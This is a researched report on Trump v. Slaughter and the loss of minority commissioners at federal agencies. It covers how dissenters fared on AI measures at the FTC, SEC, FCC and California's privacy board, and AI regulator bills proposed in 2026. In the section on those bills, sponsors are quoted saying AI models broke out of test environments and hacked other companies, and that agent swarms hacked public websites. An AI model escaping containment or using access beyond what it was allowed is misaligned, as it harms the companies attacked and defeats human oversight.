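Minority commissioners have been able to criticize a chair chosen by the president partly because the president could fire them only for a legal reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended that protection at the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026.

The FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans when President Trump began his second term, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). He made Andrew Ferguson chair, and Lina Khan resigned, as former chairs customarily do, which left two members from each party. In March 2025 he fired the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. A federal judge ordered the FTC to take her back, and she returned on a Friday, but an appeals court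 sidelined her by the following Tuesday, according to PBS's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire 3 Democratic Consumer Product Safety commissioners*. In September 2025, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and kept her out of office until it ruled. In her dissent from that order, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan objected that it let the president end bipartisanship at such agencies.

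### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it unanimously made an exception for the FTC. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his pay. The justices reasoned that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts and used none of the president's executive power. Congress relied on the decision to create dozens of commissions whose members the president could not fire at will.

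In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court refused to extend the exception to the CFPB's single director. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the CFPB into a commission. Brett Kavanaugh had relied on the same distinction between a single director and a commission as an appeals judge in the PHH case, partly because commissioners can dissent. In 2026 he joined Roberts's majority opinion in *Slaughter*, which abandons the distinction and mentions partisan balance only in passing.

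Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. Officers who use that power act for him, so he must be able to fire them, and Roberts said the first Congress accepted this when it set up the executive departments in 1789. Roberts considered the FTC's work executive because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for civil penalties. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that having several executives "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Slaughter had proposed that courts uphold any reasonable limit on removal, but Roberts replied that Congress could then put the EPA and most of the Justice Department beyond the president's control.

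Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution lets Congress and the president decide whether to protect commissioners from firing, and that they had been creating protected commissions since the 1880s. She agreed that accountability to the president was important, but said that stability and impartial administration were too, and that presidents already influenced commissions by choosing the chair and shaping the budget. She also warned that other safeguards would fail without the protection against firing. A president could get around the party caps by firing every commissioner from the other party, or reduce a commission to a lone chair.

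Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but shared part of this worry. Congress may have let commissions write rules and judge disputes only because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls those powers too. Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto and take those powers back. Gorsuch would rather have the courts limit how much power Congress can give agencies.

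### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve's board while she fought her removal. President Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025, alleging that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, held that before firing a governor, the president must give her notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The majority did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify firing Cook.

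The majority upheld the law that protects Federal Reserve governors, although the government had not challenged it. It compared the Federal Reserve with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept out of the president's control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era precedents when other officials claim protection. Commissions that regulate broadcasting, securities trading or reactors will struggle to find such precedents.

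*Slaughter* formally settles only the status of FTC commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the protections at dozens of other agencies as precarious. Some commissions' statutes never included such protection. Gorsuch names the SEC and the Federal Election Commission, where presidents had by custom not fired commissioners without cause.

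### Who is left to dissent

The removals began well before the ruling. In March 2025, President Trump's press secretary answered "No" when a reporter asked whether Trump would appoint Democrats to the commissions, according to The Washington Times (2025). Trump fired three Democrats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Democrat Ellen Weintraub from the Federal Election Commission. Weintraub had served for 23 years, 18 of them after her term expired, and did not sue, according to Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter*. In June 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

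According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence*, 23 of the 33 full-time boards and commissions have party-balance rules, and nearly 40 percent of those 23 have no Democrats.

The FTC had two members, both Republicans, when the Court ruled. The SEC lost its last Democrat, Caroline Crenshaw, in January 2026 and has had three Republicans and two empty seats since. Michael Selig, a Republican, was the CFTC's only member in April. But the FCC still had one Democrat, Anna Gomez, in early 2026, and the NRC had two, Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano.

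Dissents therefore continue only at commissions that still have a member who might dissent. Gomez dissented in July 2025 when the FCC voted 2–1 to approve the takeover of Paramount, which owns CBS. At the FTC and the SEC, a dissent would now have to come from a Republican opposing a Republican chair. At a commission with one member, nobody can dissent. If the Senate confirms the Democrats President Trump nominated to the SEC and the CFTC in November 2026, both agencies will again have minority members, but he could fire them.

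Public Knowledge compares the FCC, where Gomez has toured the country to object to pressure on broadcasters, with the FTC, where no commissioner publicly opposes the chair. It concludes that the FCC performs better with a minority member. The group agrees with Gomez on most of these disputes, so its conclusion is weak evidence that her presence leads to better decisions. But the comparison shows that one outvoted commissioner can draw attention to a decision that might otherwise get little.

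The power to fire also changes the bargaining before a vote. In the earlier example, a vacancy left the chair with only two votes for a safety rule of strictness 10, and she had to lower it to 7.9 or less to win the vote of Adams, a minority commissioner. If the president fires Adams, the chair has a 2–1 majority and can pass the rule at 10, as long as three members make a quorum. The FTC's two Democrats were in Adams's position after Khan resigned, because the two Republicans could not pass anything without a vote from one of them.

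Members of the president's own party have less freedom too. Public Knowledge recalls that William Kennard, the Democrat who chaired the FCC in the late 1990s, sometimes passed an item with the vote of Michael Powell, a Republican, while a more liberal Democrat and a more conservative Republican dissented. It argues that commissioners oppose their own chair only when they cannot be fired for it. A president has more reason to fire a majority member whose defection would defeat a rule than a minority member who always loses. He may tolerate the minority member because firing her would publicize her objections and gain him nothing.

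### Control by the president and criticism of the president

Supporters of the ruling can answer that commissioners were never fully independent. Roberts wrote that commissioners insulated from the president were still subject to politics and often became more dependent on Congress. Gorsuch cited Humphrey, a former congressman who joined the FTC after losing a Senate race and had close ties to lumber companies that the agency had investigated. If commissioners are political appointees anyway, voters have a better claim to control them through the president than a party's Senate leaders do.

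That argument justifies control over votes that decide something much better than it justifies removing a member who always loses. An outvoted commissioner does not stop the president from carrying out his program, and her dissent helps voters judge it. Commissioners also vote on the record and sign their dissents, which makes it harder for them to hide behind one another, as Hamilton feared members of a council would. The minority isn't always outvoted, though. In early 2025 the FTC's Democrats could have blocked the new chair's proposals until the Senate confirmed a third Republican, and a president might reasonably say that voters had not chosen that.

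Policy may also swing faster. The law firm Gibson Dunn's alert *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts more volatility between administrations. The FCC's Democrats waited until September 2023 for the third vote they needed to restore net neutrality. A new president could now get a majority on the first day by firing two members of the other party. The commission would still have to take public comments and give a defensible explanation before changing a rule, as the CFPB's directors had to, but it could drop lawsuits at once.

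### What remains of the party caps

*Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (NPR, via Michigan Public, 2026) describes the ruling as effectively ending the requirement that the FTC be bipartisan. That is fair in practice, but the limit of three commissioners from one party is still law. Roberts noted in a footnote that the Court usually strikes an invalid removal clause and leaves the rest of the statute standing, but he left that question for a later case. For now the FTC keeps its five seats, seven-year terms and party limit, so the president can't lawfully add a fourth Republican, but he can leave the other two seats empty.

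The party caps may be challenged next. Before the ruling, Sharfman and Morgan argued in *The President Is Not Required to Appoint Officers of the Opposing Party* that if Congress can't restrict whom the president fires, it can't restrict the party of those he appoints either. Spitalnick replied in *Constitutional Institutional Equilibrium* that the Constitution treats the two powers differently, since the president shares the appointment power with the Senate. He compared the caps with other qualifications for office, such as the first Congress's requirement that the attorney general be "learned in the law".

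*Slaughter* supports Sharfman and Morgan's argument, because Roberts wrote that Congress may not "saddle" the president with people he cannot work with. But a party cap doesn't force any particular person on him, since he can choose an independent or a Democrat who agrees with him. That flexibility makes a cap easier to defend in court but less useful as a guarantee of real opposition.

A case over party limits could arise from the Postal Service, whose board may have no more than five governors from one party. *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* (Heckman and Wagner 2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration had sent the Senate only Republican nominees. Sharfman and Morgan doubt that anyone could sue if the Senate confirmed too many members of one party, because a company would have to prove that a 5–0 Republican SEC treated it differently than a 3–2 one would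 have. They may overstate this hurdle. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled for a Pepsi distributor challenging a National Labor Relations Board decision, because the president had appointed three of the board's members unlawfully. The company did not have to show that lawfully appointed members would have decided differently.

### Repairs Congress could try

Congress could require four members for a quorum. If a five-member commission can have at most three members from one party, the president would have to keep at least one member from outside his party for the commission to act. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies and that some commissions already have quorums in their statutes. A four-member quorum therefore looks constitutional, as long as the party caps survive.

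Requiring four votes to act would go further, because a fourth member would have to agree, but it would also be riskier in court. The president could fire a commissioner who blocked his program, but he could not install a replacement without the Senate, so the agency could not act. A court might see that as the kind of interference with executive power that *Slaughter* forbids.

Both rules can leave an agency unable to act. In July 2026 President Trump fired members of the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, over its failure to adopt voter identification and security measures (Turley, *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission*, 2026). The departures left it with no commissioners and no quorum (The Federalist, *By Firing Election Bureaucrats Trump Is Just Doing What SCOTUS Ruled*, 2026). A president who wants less regulation may not mind an agency that can't write rules,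 but he would mind if it couldn't repeal them. Under a quorum of four, the SEC could not have repealed any rules in 2026, because it had only three members.

A law that ordered the president to fill a minority seat by a deadline would probably be struck down, because the Constitution leaves the choice of nominees to him. Congress could instead bar votes on major rules once a minority seat had been empty for, say, 180 days. This would work like a quorum requirement with a grace period and would probably be as lawful. The clock would have to stop while the Senate considered a nominee, or a hostile Senate could block major rules by delaying confirmation.

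Rights to staff and documents raise fewer constitutional problems because they do not affect the president's power to fire anyone. The NRC's 1980 reorganization already requires its chair to keep the other commissioners informed, and Congress could extend that duty to other commissions. It could also copy the CFTC's law on publishing dissents. According to Phillips's *Dissenting Commissioners*, the FTC released Commissioner Rohit Chopra's 2019 dissent from a settlement with Google and YouTube with passages removed and did not explain why. That October, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that a CFTC majority could not stop two colleagues from publishing their views, but he based this on the CFTC's statute, so members of other commissions may have no such right. Publication rights also have no effect when minority seats are vacant, as they have been at the CFTC.

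Congress could also tell judges to examine a rule more strictly if no minority member voted for it. Since *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the change would mainly affect how they review its evidence and reasoning. Congress already sets that standard of review, and a stricter one would not limit the president's power to fire commissioners. The president would have a reason to keep a minority member whose support made rules safer in court, but also a reason to choose one who always agreed. Existing rules would also be harder to repeal, since a repeal without minority support would face the same scrutiny.

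Another option is to give removal protection to critics who have no vote. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own work, and the Court has long distinguished investigating from enforcing. A protected panel could review a commission's proposals and publish objections, much as the EPA's science advisers do, and Congress could require the commission to answer them. The panel could not have the final say. In August 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in *Constitutionality of the Foreign Service Grievance Board’s Oversight Authority* that a board whose members the secretary of state could remove only for cause could not overrule him on diplomats' grievances.

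Any of these laws would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The Senate can act alone by refusing to confirm the president's nominees unless he also nominates people for the minority seats. It will soon have more reason to, because a Democratic-led Congress is about to take office. A Republican choice for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is racing to win confirmation before then, according to Law360's *EEOC Pick Faces Time Crunch As Shift In Congress Looms*. But *Slaughter* weakens this kind of bargain, because the president can fire the Democrats once the Senate has confirmed the Republicans. Senators could then retaliate only by blocking other nominees he wanted.

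## Dissents on AI rules so far

While the federal commissions still had minority members, the SEC (in 2023) and the FCC and FTC (in 2024) each approved an AI measure 3–2 along party lines. After the 2024 election, Republican majorities reversed, withdrew or shelved all three measures. California's privacy board also split over AI, but later adopted a narrower text that the dissenting member supported.

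### The FTC and Rytr

Rytr sold a generative AI tool that drafted more than 40 kinds of text, from e-mails to song lyrics. One option wrote customer reviews from a few keywords, and subscribers who paid $29 a month could produce as many as they liked. In September 2024, the FTC's three Democrats accused the company of breaking the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, because businesses could post the drafts as reviews by real customers. According to the complaint, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer a review-writing service again.

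The Democrats relied on two legal theories, and the two Republicans divided the rebuttals between them. The first theory was that Rytr had given others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that the FTC had traditionally used this theory against companies that sold things deceptive in themselves, such as mislabeled art, or that supplied false marketing claims for their customers to repeat. A company whose product also had honest uses was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would misuse it. The Democrats hadn't identified any published Rytr review. Their theory, he argued, would apply equally to makers of pencils and word processors. He conceded that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no honest use.

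The second theory was that the service was unfair, meaning that it was likely to cause substantial injury that its benefits didn't outweigh. Holyoak called the injury speculative and said her colleagues had ignored the benefits, such as saving time for customers with something honest to say. Even if Rytr had broken the law, she thought a complete ban on the service went too far. She also objected to using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject, since other companies change their behavior in response anyway.

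The majority approved the final order, including the ban, that December, and both Republicans dissented again. They had little to bargain with, because the Democrats had three votes and Rytr had already agreed to the terms and removed the feature. But their statements mattered more than Holyoak's dissent on click-to-cancel subscriptions, where trade groups made many of the same arguments in court. Rytr had settled and had no reason to sue, so no judge was going to examine the commission's legal theory, and the dissents put the arguments against that theory on the record.

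In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and try to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025, Ferguson, by then the chair, and Mark Meador, the only other member, voted 2–0 to set the Rytr order aside. The table compares the dissents with the reasons the two commissioners gave in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*.

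| Subject | The dissents in 2024 | The FTC's reasons in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the means to deceive | Rytr fits neither traditional kind of case, and otherwise the FTC must show knowledge | Rytr fits none of three recognized kinds of case, the third being knowledge |
| Evidence of fake reviews | No published review identified | The same, with citations to both dissents |
| Comparison with other tools | Pencils, paper, printers, word processors | Ferguson's list, quoted |
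| Benefits to consumers | Quick first drafts that users can edit | The same |
| Effect on innovation | Risks "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle" | Ferguson's sentence, quoted, plus the president's executive order and the Action Plan |
| Scope of the ban | Too broad even if Rytr broke the law | Not discussed |
| Settlements as a way to test theories | Objectionable | Not discussed |

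These borrowings are more explicit than those in the FCC's repeal of net neutrality, but here too the dissenter had become chair, so they don't show that the dissent changed anyone's mind. The Action Plan explains the timing. The dissents may explain why the FTC picked this order, since Ferguson had already attacked it in detail, which made it an obvious candidate.

The FTC announced the Rytr case alongside four others involving AI, all of which had the support of all five commissioners. When the new majority set aside the Rytr order, it cited one of those four, a settlement with the legal-services company DoNotPay, as the kind of enforcement it would continue. That fits the theory that split decisions are easier to reverse than unanimous ones, but the unanimous votes probably reflected the strength of the evidence, since those companies had allegedly deceived their own customers, for example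 about what their AI could do.

The commission had no Democratic member to dissent from the reversal. One might have asked whether Rytr, with customers generating 10,000 reviews apiece, had reason to know what some of them were doing. Ferguson and Meador dealt with that point briefly, writing that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew of any misuse or that anyone had published the reviews. Rytr consented to the reversal, so the FTC could skip its usual procedure for reopening an order, and the company had no reason to appeal. The arguments for keeping the order therefore got less scrutiny in 2025 than Rytr's arguments had in 2024.

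### The SEC and the spreadsheet

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on software that brokers and investment advisers use to predict or influence what their customers do. Gary Gensler, the Democratic chair, worried that a firm might program an app to steer customers toward whatever earned the firm most. The rule would have required firms to find such conflicts of interest and eliminate or neutralize them, rather than only disclose them to customers. The commission approved the proposal 3–2, according to the retirement-plan trade group NAPA.

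The dispute centered on the definition of "covered technology", which included any analytical, technological or computational method that predicts or guides investors' behavior. The SEC acknowledged that some spreadsheets would qualify, and Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, wrote that mathematical formulas and commonly used software could too. She was more troubled that the majority had given up on disclosure, because securities law assumes that informed investors can think for themselves. She also doubted the SEC's estimates that the initial work would take 25 hours for firms with simple technology and 350 for firms with complex technology, and she expected small firms to stop using useful tools.

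Uyeda (2023), the other Republican, made some of the same points in *Statement on the Proposals re*. He suggested that the proposal might cover even an abacus. He argued that rules adopted in 2019 already covered conflicts of interest when brokers make recommendations, and that the SEC should have limited the proposal to whatever those rules missed. He also complained that the commission had a pattern of proposing something outlandish, taking public comments on that, and then adopting a different rule that the public had not seen in full.

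Doubts about the definition extended beyond the minority. Caroline Crenshaw, a Democrat, recalled in *Remarks at the SEC Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Industry* (2025) that she had asked at the time whether the scope was appropriate. That September, William Birdthistle, who ran the SEC division responsible for investment advisers and helped draft the proposal, told Congress that its breadth concerned him too, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Considering Modified Version of Much Maligned Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*. In May 2024, Gensler said in *Jack Bogle, Haystacks, and Putting the Interest of the Clients First* that he had asked the staff to consider seeking comment on a modified version. PLANADVISER reported that the SEC's agenda gave October 2024 as a nonbinding target.

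Gensler said the substance of the comment letters had persuaded him, and did not mention the dissents. The commenters didn't need Peirce and Uyeda to supply their arguments, since Peirce's footnotes cite letters from 2021 in which Wealthfront, Morgan Stanley and the Cato Institute told the SEC that its existing rules were enough. The SEC's defeat in the 2023 share-repurchase case may also have made it more careful about answering comments.

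The dissents could still have mattered because of the vote count. With two certain votes against him, Gensler needed both of the other Democrats, so Crenshaw's doubts about the scope would have mattered more than if a Republican had been willing to join him. A second round of comments would also have addressed Uyeda's complaint about rules that change at the last moment. Dissenters could not plausibly claim more influence than that, and the public never saw a revised text.

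In June 2025, under a Republican majority, the SEC withdrew the proposal. Its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025) covers 14 proposals and gives no reason except that the commission no longer intended to finish them. One dated from October 2020, when Republicans also held the majority, so the SEC was not withdrawing only Democratic proposals that Republicans had opposed. In *Artificial Fears and Human Intelligence*, three months earlier, Peirce (2025) had cited her dissent and said the SEC had tried to regulate "broadly and clumsily". But an agency has much less to explain when it drops a proposal than when it repeals a rule, so the majority did not need her arguments.

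### Labels on political advertisements

In July 2024, the FCC's three Democrats voted to propose that political ads on television and radio disclose any AI-generated content. Both Republicans voted no. The commission approved the proposal on July 10 but released it about two weeks later, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote* (2024).

In the longer dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, Carr (2024) argued that Congress had given the Federal Election Commission exclusive power over disclosures in campaign advertising, and that courts would not defer to the FCC after *Loper Bright*. He also objected to the timing, since the public would still be commenting in September, when early voting began. The law requires stations to give rival candidates equal opportunities and forbids them to censor what candidates broadcast,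 so he could not see what a station was supposed to do when a candidate refused to disclose.

Two of his objections concerned how the rule would work in practice. The FCC's definition covered images, audio and video made with "computational technology", which he thought would include cropping a photograph. He predicted that lawyers would tell clients to label every advertisement and that viewers would learn nothing from the labels. The FCC also had no power over streaming services and social media, so the same advertisement would have a label on television and none online. Nathan Simington, the other Republican, dissented because the rule would put an extra burden on broadcasters but not on their online competitors, according to the American Legal Blogger (2024).

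The FCC adopted no final rule before the election, and Carr became chair in January 2025. He could then let the proposal die by never scheduling a vote, and he didn't have to explain why. His dissent had no visible effect on the three Democrats, and as chair he didn't need it to stop the rule.

In October 2026, a month before the midterm elections, the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen its limits on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Removing a restriction late in a campaign is less disruptive than imposing one, but it still changes the rules for political speech just before a vote, which Carr had opposed in 2024. The request also related to a February 2024 decision in which all five commissioners agreed that the federal limits on robocalls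 applied to AI-generated voices.

### Overriding state AI laws

The parties switched sides in arguments about authority once the Republicans had the majority. In September 2025, the FCC under Carr opened an inquiry into state and local AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*, the FCC asked, among other things, whether it should override such laws without waiting for a company to complain. Carr cited the FCC's power to act against state laws that prevent companies from building communications networks.

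Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, called the agency's authority to do this "dubious at best" and advised her colleagues to stay on firm legal ground, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight. In reply comments posted by the California Attorney General, a group of state attorneys general argued that the inquiry went far beyond the FCC's powers and gave the public too little notice of which laws it might override.

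Carr had made the same kind of argument about political advertisements, writing that Congress had given the FCC specific, narrow powers and that a general power could not fill the gaps. His two positions are compatible if a state AI law stops a company from building a network, but few AI laws have much to do with cables or antennas. Gomez had taken a broader view of the FCC's authority in 2024, when she joined the majority that proposed the labels.

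Her objection has not stopped the project. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FCC to look into a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*. Carr told senators that month that he would be "open-minded" about it (FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025)).

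The same order also required the FTC to write a policy statement on state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs" of AI models. In 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to publish a draft in which it argued that federal law overrides such laws where the two conflict. The commission had no minority member to question this argument, so objections had to come through public comments, which were due by July 31.

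The FCC may soon be in the same position. According to *Senate Republicans Rush to Confirm Trump's FCC Nominee* (Yildirim, 2026), Republicans had a 2–1 majority there in November 2026, and the Senate was hurrying to consider a third Republican, Carr's aide Danielle Thumann Severs, whose confirmation could lead to an all-Republican commission.

### California's automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency is the only body in this section where a dissenter later voted yes. None of the five seats on its board is reserved for a political party. The governor chooses two members, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative houses choose one each. The dissenter, Alastair Mactaggart, is a real-estate developer who had financed the 2020 ballot measure that created the agency, so nobody could easily dismiss him as an opponent of privacy law.

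In November 2024, the board voted 4–1 to begin formal rulemaking on risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decision-making. Mactaggart dissented, arguing that the draft went beyond the law voters had approved and would cover a great deal of ordinary software. Dissenters at the SEC and the FCC had made much the same argument about their agencies' definitions.

The draft covered technology that replaced human decisions or "substantially facilitated" them, which included using a computer's output as a key factor. Suppose a loan officer reads a computer-generated score, looks at the applicant's file and then decides. If the score was a key factor, the draft would in many cases have required the lender to let applicants opt out. The final text covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces the human decision. This does not include the lender if the officer understands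 the score, considers the other relevant information and has the authority to override the score. The board also dropped the draft's definition of artificial intelligence and took behavioral advertising out of the automated-decision rules.

The board adopted the narrower rules unanimously in July 2025. Mactaggart had asked for changes of this kind, but so had business groups, state legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom, who wrote to the agency that April. The governor appoints two of the five members, including the chair, and so has more influence than one outvoted member. Mactaggart's vote shows that the changes met enough of his objections for him to support the rules, but it is weaker evidence that he brought them about.

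### Three kinds of outcome

| Outcome | Case | Vote | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text changed before adoption | California's automated-decision rules | 4–1 to begin, unanimous to adopt | Beyond the law, and too much ordinary software covered |
| Policy dropped after an election | FTC order against Rytr | 3–2 to issue, 2–0 to set aside | No proof that anyone was deceived or that Rytr knew of misuse |
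| Policy dropped after an election | SEC proposal on predictive analytics | 3–2 to propose, later withdrawn | Spreadsheets covered, existing rules duplicated |
| Policy dropped after an election | FCC proposal on political advertisements | 3–2 to propose, never adopted | No authority, and online advertisements left out |
| No visible effect | FCC inquiry into state AI laws | Separate statement by Gomez | Doubtful authority |

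The SEC proposal nearly belonged in the first group. If the Democrats had kept the White House in 2024, Gensler's staff might well have produced a narrower version, while the Rytr order would probably have stood and the FCC might have required its labels. The minority's objections would then have influenced one of the three federal measures, the SEC proposal, where commenters, the staff and a member of the majority shared them.

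## AI regulators proposed in 2026

The main AI safety bills before Congress in December 2026 would put the regulator inside a cabinet department, under a secretary whom the president can fire. Most proposals for a regulator run by a group have come from outside Congress. The bills' sponsors have said a good deal about why AI needs a regulator, but they don't explain in their announcements why one person should run it.

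### An under secretary of commerce

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a new under secretary of commerce for AI security 180 days to write three sets of rules. One would set minimum requirements for the documents in which large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Another would govern the licensing of private auditors, called independent verification organizations, that assess the largest developers. The last would define which changes to a model or safety framework are big enough to trigger new duties.

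The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls this rulemaking authority narrow. Its subject is narrow, but it requires some broad judgments. Before licensing an auditor, the under secretary must find its methods adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that the model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Engineers can help estimate that risk, but how much benefit would justify it is a political question that would probably divide the members of a commission.

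The under secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. The auditors' assessments apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An under secretary who thought a developer with $6 billion in revenue posed no catastrophic risk could exempt it by raising the revenue threshold to $7 billion. The public could comment first, and the bill requires the under secretary to review the thresholds every two years and publish the reasons for each decision, but there would be no fellow commissioners to read the draft and vote against it.

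The bill's closest equivalent to fellow commissioners is its panels of experts, which would advise on granting and revoking auditors' licenses. The under secretary would set the panels' procedures. The provision that creates the panels doesn't require anyone to publish their advice or respond to it, whereas the EPA must explain any important departure from what its air-quality scientists recommend.

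The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation, which the department's other under secretaries need. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, objects that the bill creates the office on which the whole scheme depends in a single line of its definitions. Skipping confirmation would make the 180-day deadlines easier to meet, but senators would lose the chance to question the nominee or bargain over the appointment. Appointment without confirmation is probably constitutional. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the health secretary's appointment of a federal health panel because the secretary could fire its members at will and review their recommendations.

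According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the commerce secretary would keep the most drastic power, to suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

Obernolte said regulation had to keep pace with AI without undermining American innovation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His cosponsor Scott Franklin stressed that the bill covers only a handful of companies. Both were explaining the bill's scope, not its choice of a single official.

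In June, Obernolte and Trahan had circulated an earlier, much longer draft of the bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have given the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing AI testing center, under a director whom the secretary appoints, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Congress may therefore have chosen a single head because it was building on an office that already had one.

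*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), a commentary on the June draft, comes closest to giving a reason for choosing Commerce. Bullock argues that the federal government needs to build expertise in regulating AI before an emergency, and that the department has decades of experience in writing complex rules that no state agency can match. This is a good argument against leaving the job to the states, but it doesn't bear on whether the regulator should have one head or several, since commissions such as the SEC and FERC write complex rules too.

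Bullock also admits that the main weakness of relying on one department is that the law would do little if the people running it didn't care to enforce it. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. Bullock would still pass a corrected version so that a later official who wanted the legal powers would have them. A commission with a minority member would at least have someone in a position to object in the meantime.

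In November, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that would create an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary, so one official would still be in charge. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version would no longer override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

### Other bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act would also put its regulator in the Commerce Department but give it much more power. Representatives Don Beyer (D-VA), Sara Jacobs (D-CA), and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) released an outline in November and later a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them, and that the commerce secretary could block a release.

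CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A single department would make these decisions, though few made by any existing commission have been as consequential. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the secretary's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately.

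*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons for the bill. Jacobs said companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy wanted clear rules, an outside check on the companies' work and room for states to add safeguards. Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings, and said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. None of them discussed who should head the regulator.

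Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. It too relies on a new Commerce Department regulator, and private auditors would do the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff wrote that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. He praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. He meant independent of the companies, which wouldn't stop the department from ignoring the monitors' findings.

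Two bills would place AI oversight in other departments. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in 2025 and pressed for a vote on in September 2026. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department, mandatory for developers above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), the senators argued that swarms of AI agents had hacked public websites and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". That is a reason for government testing, which a commission could also run.

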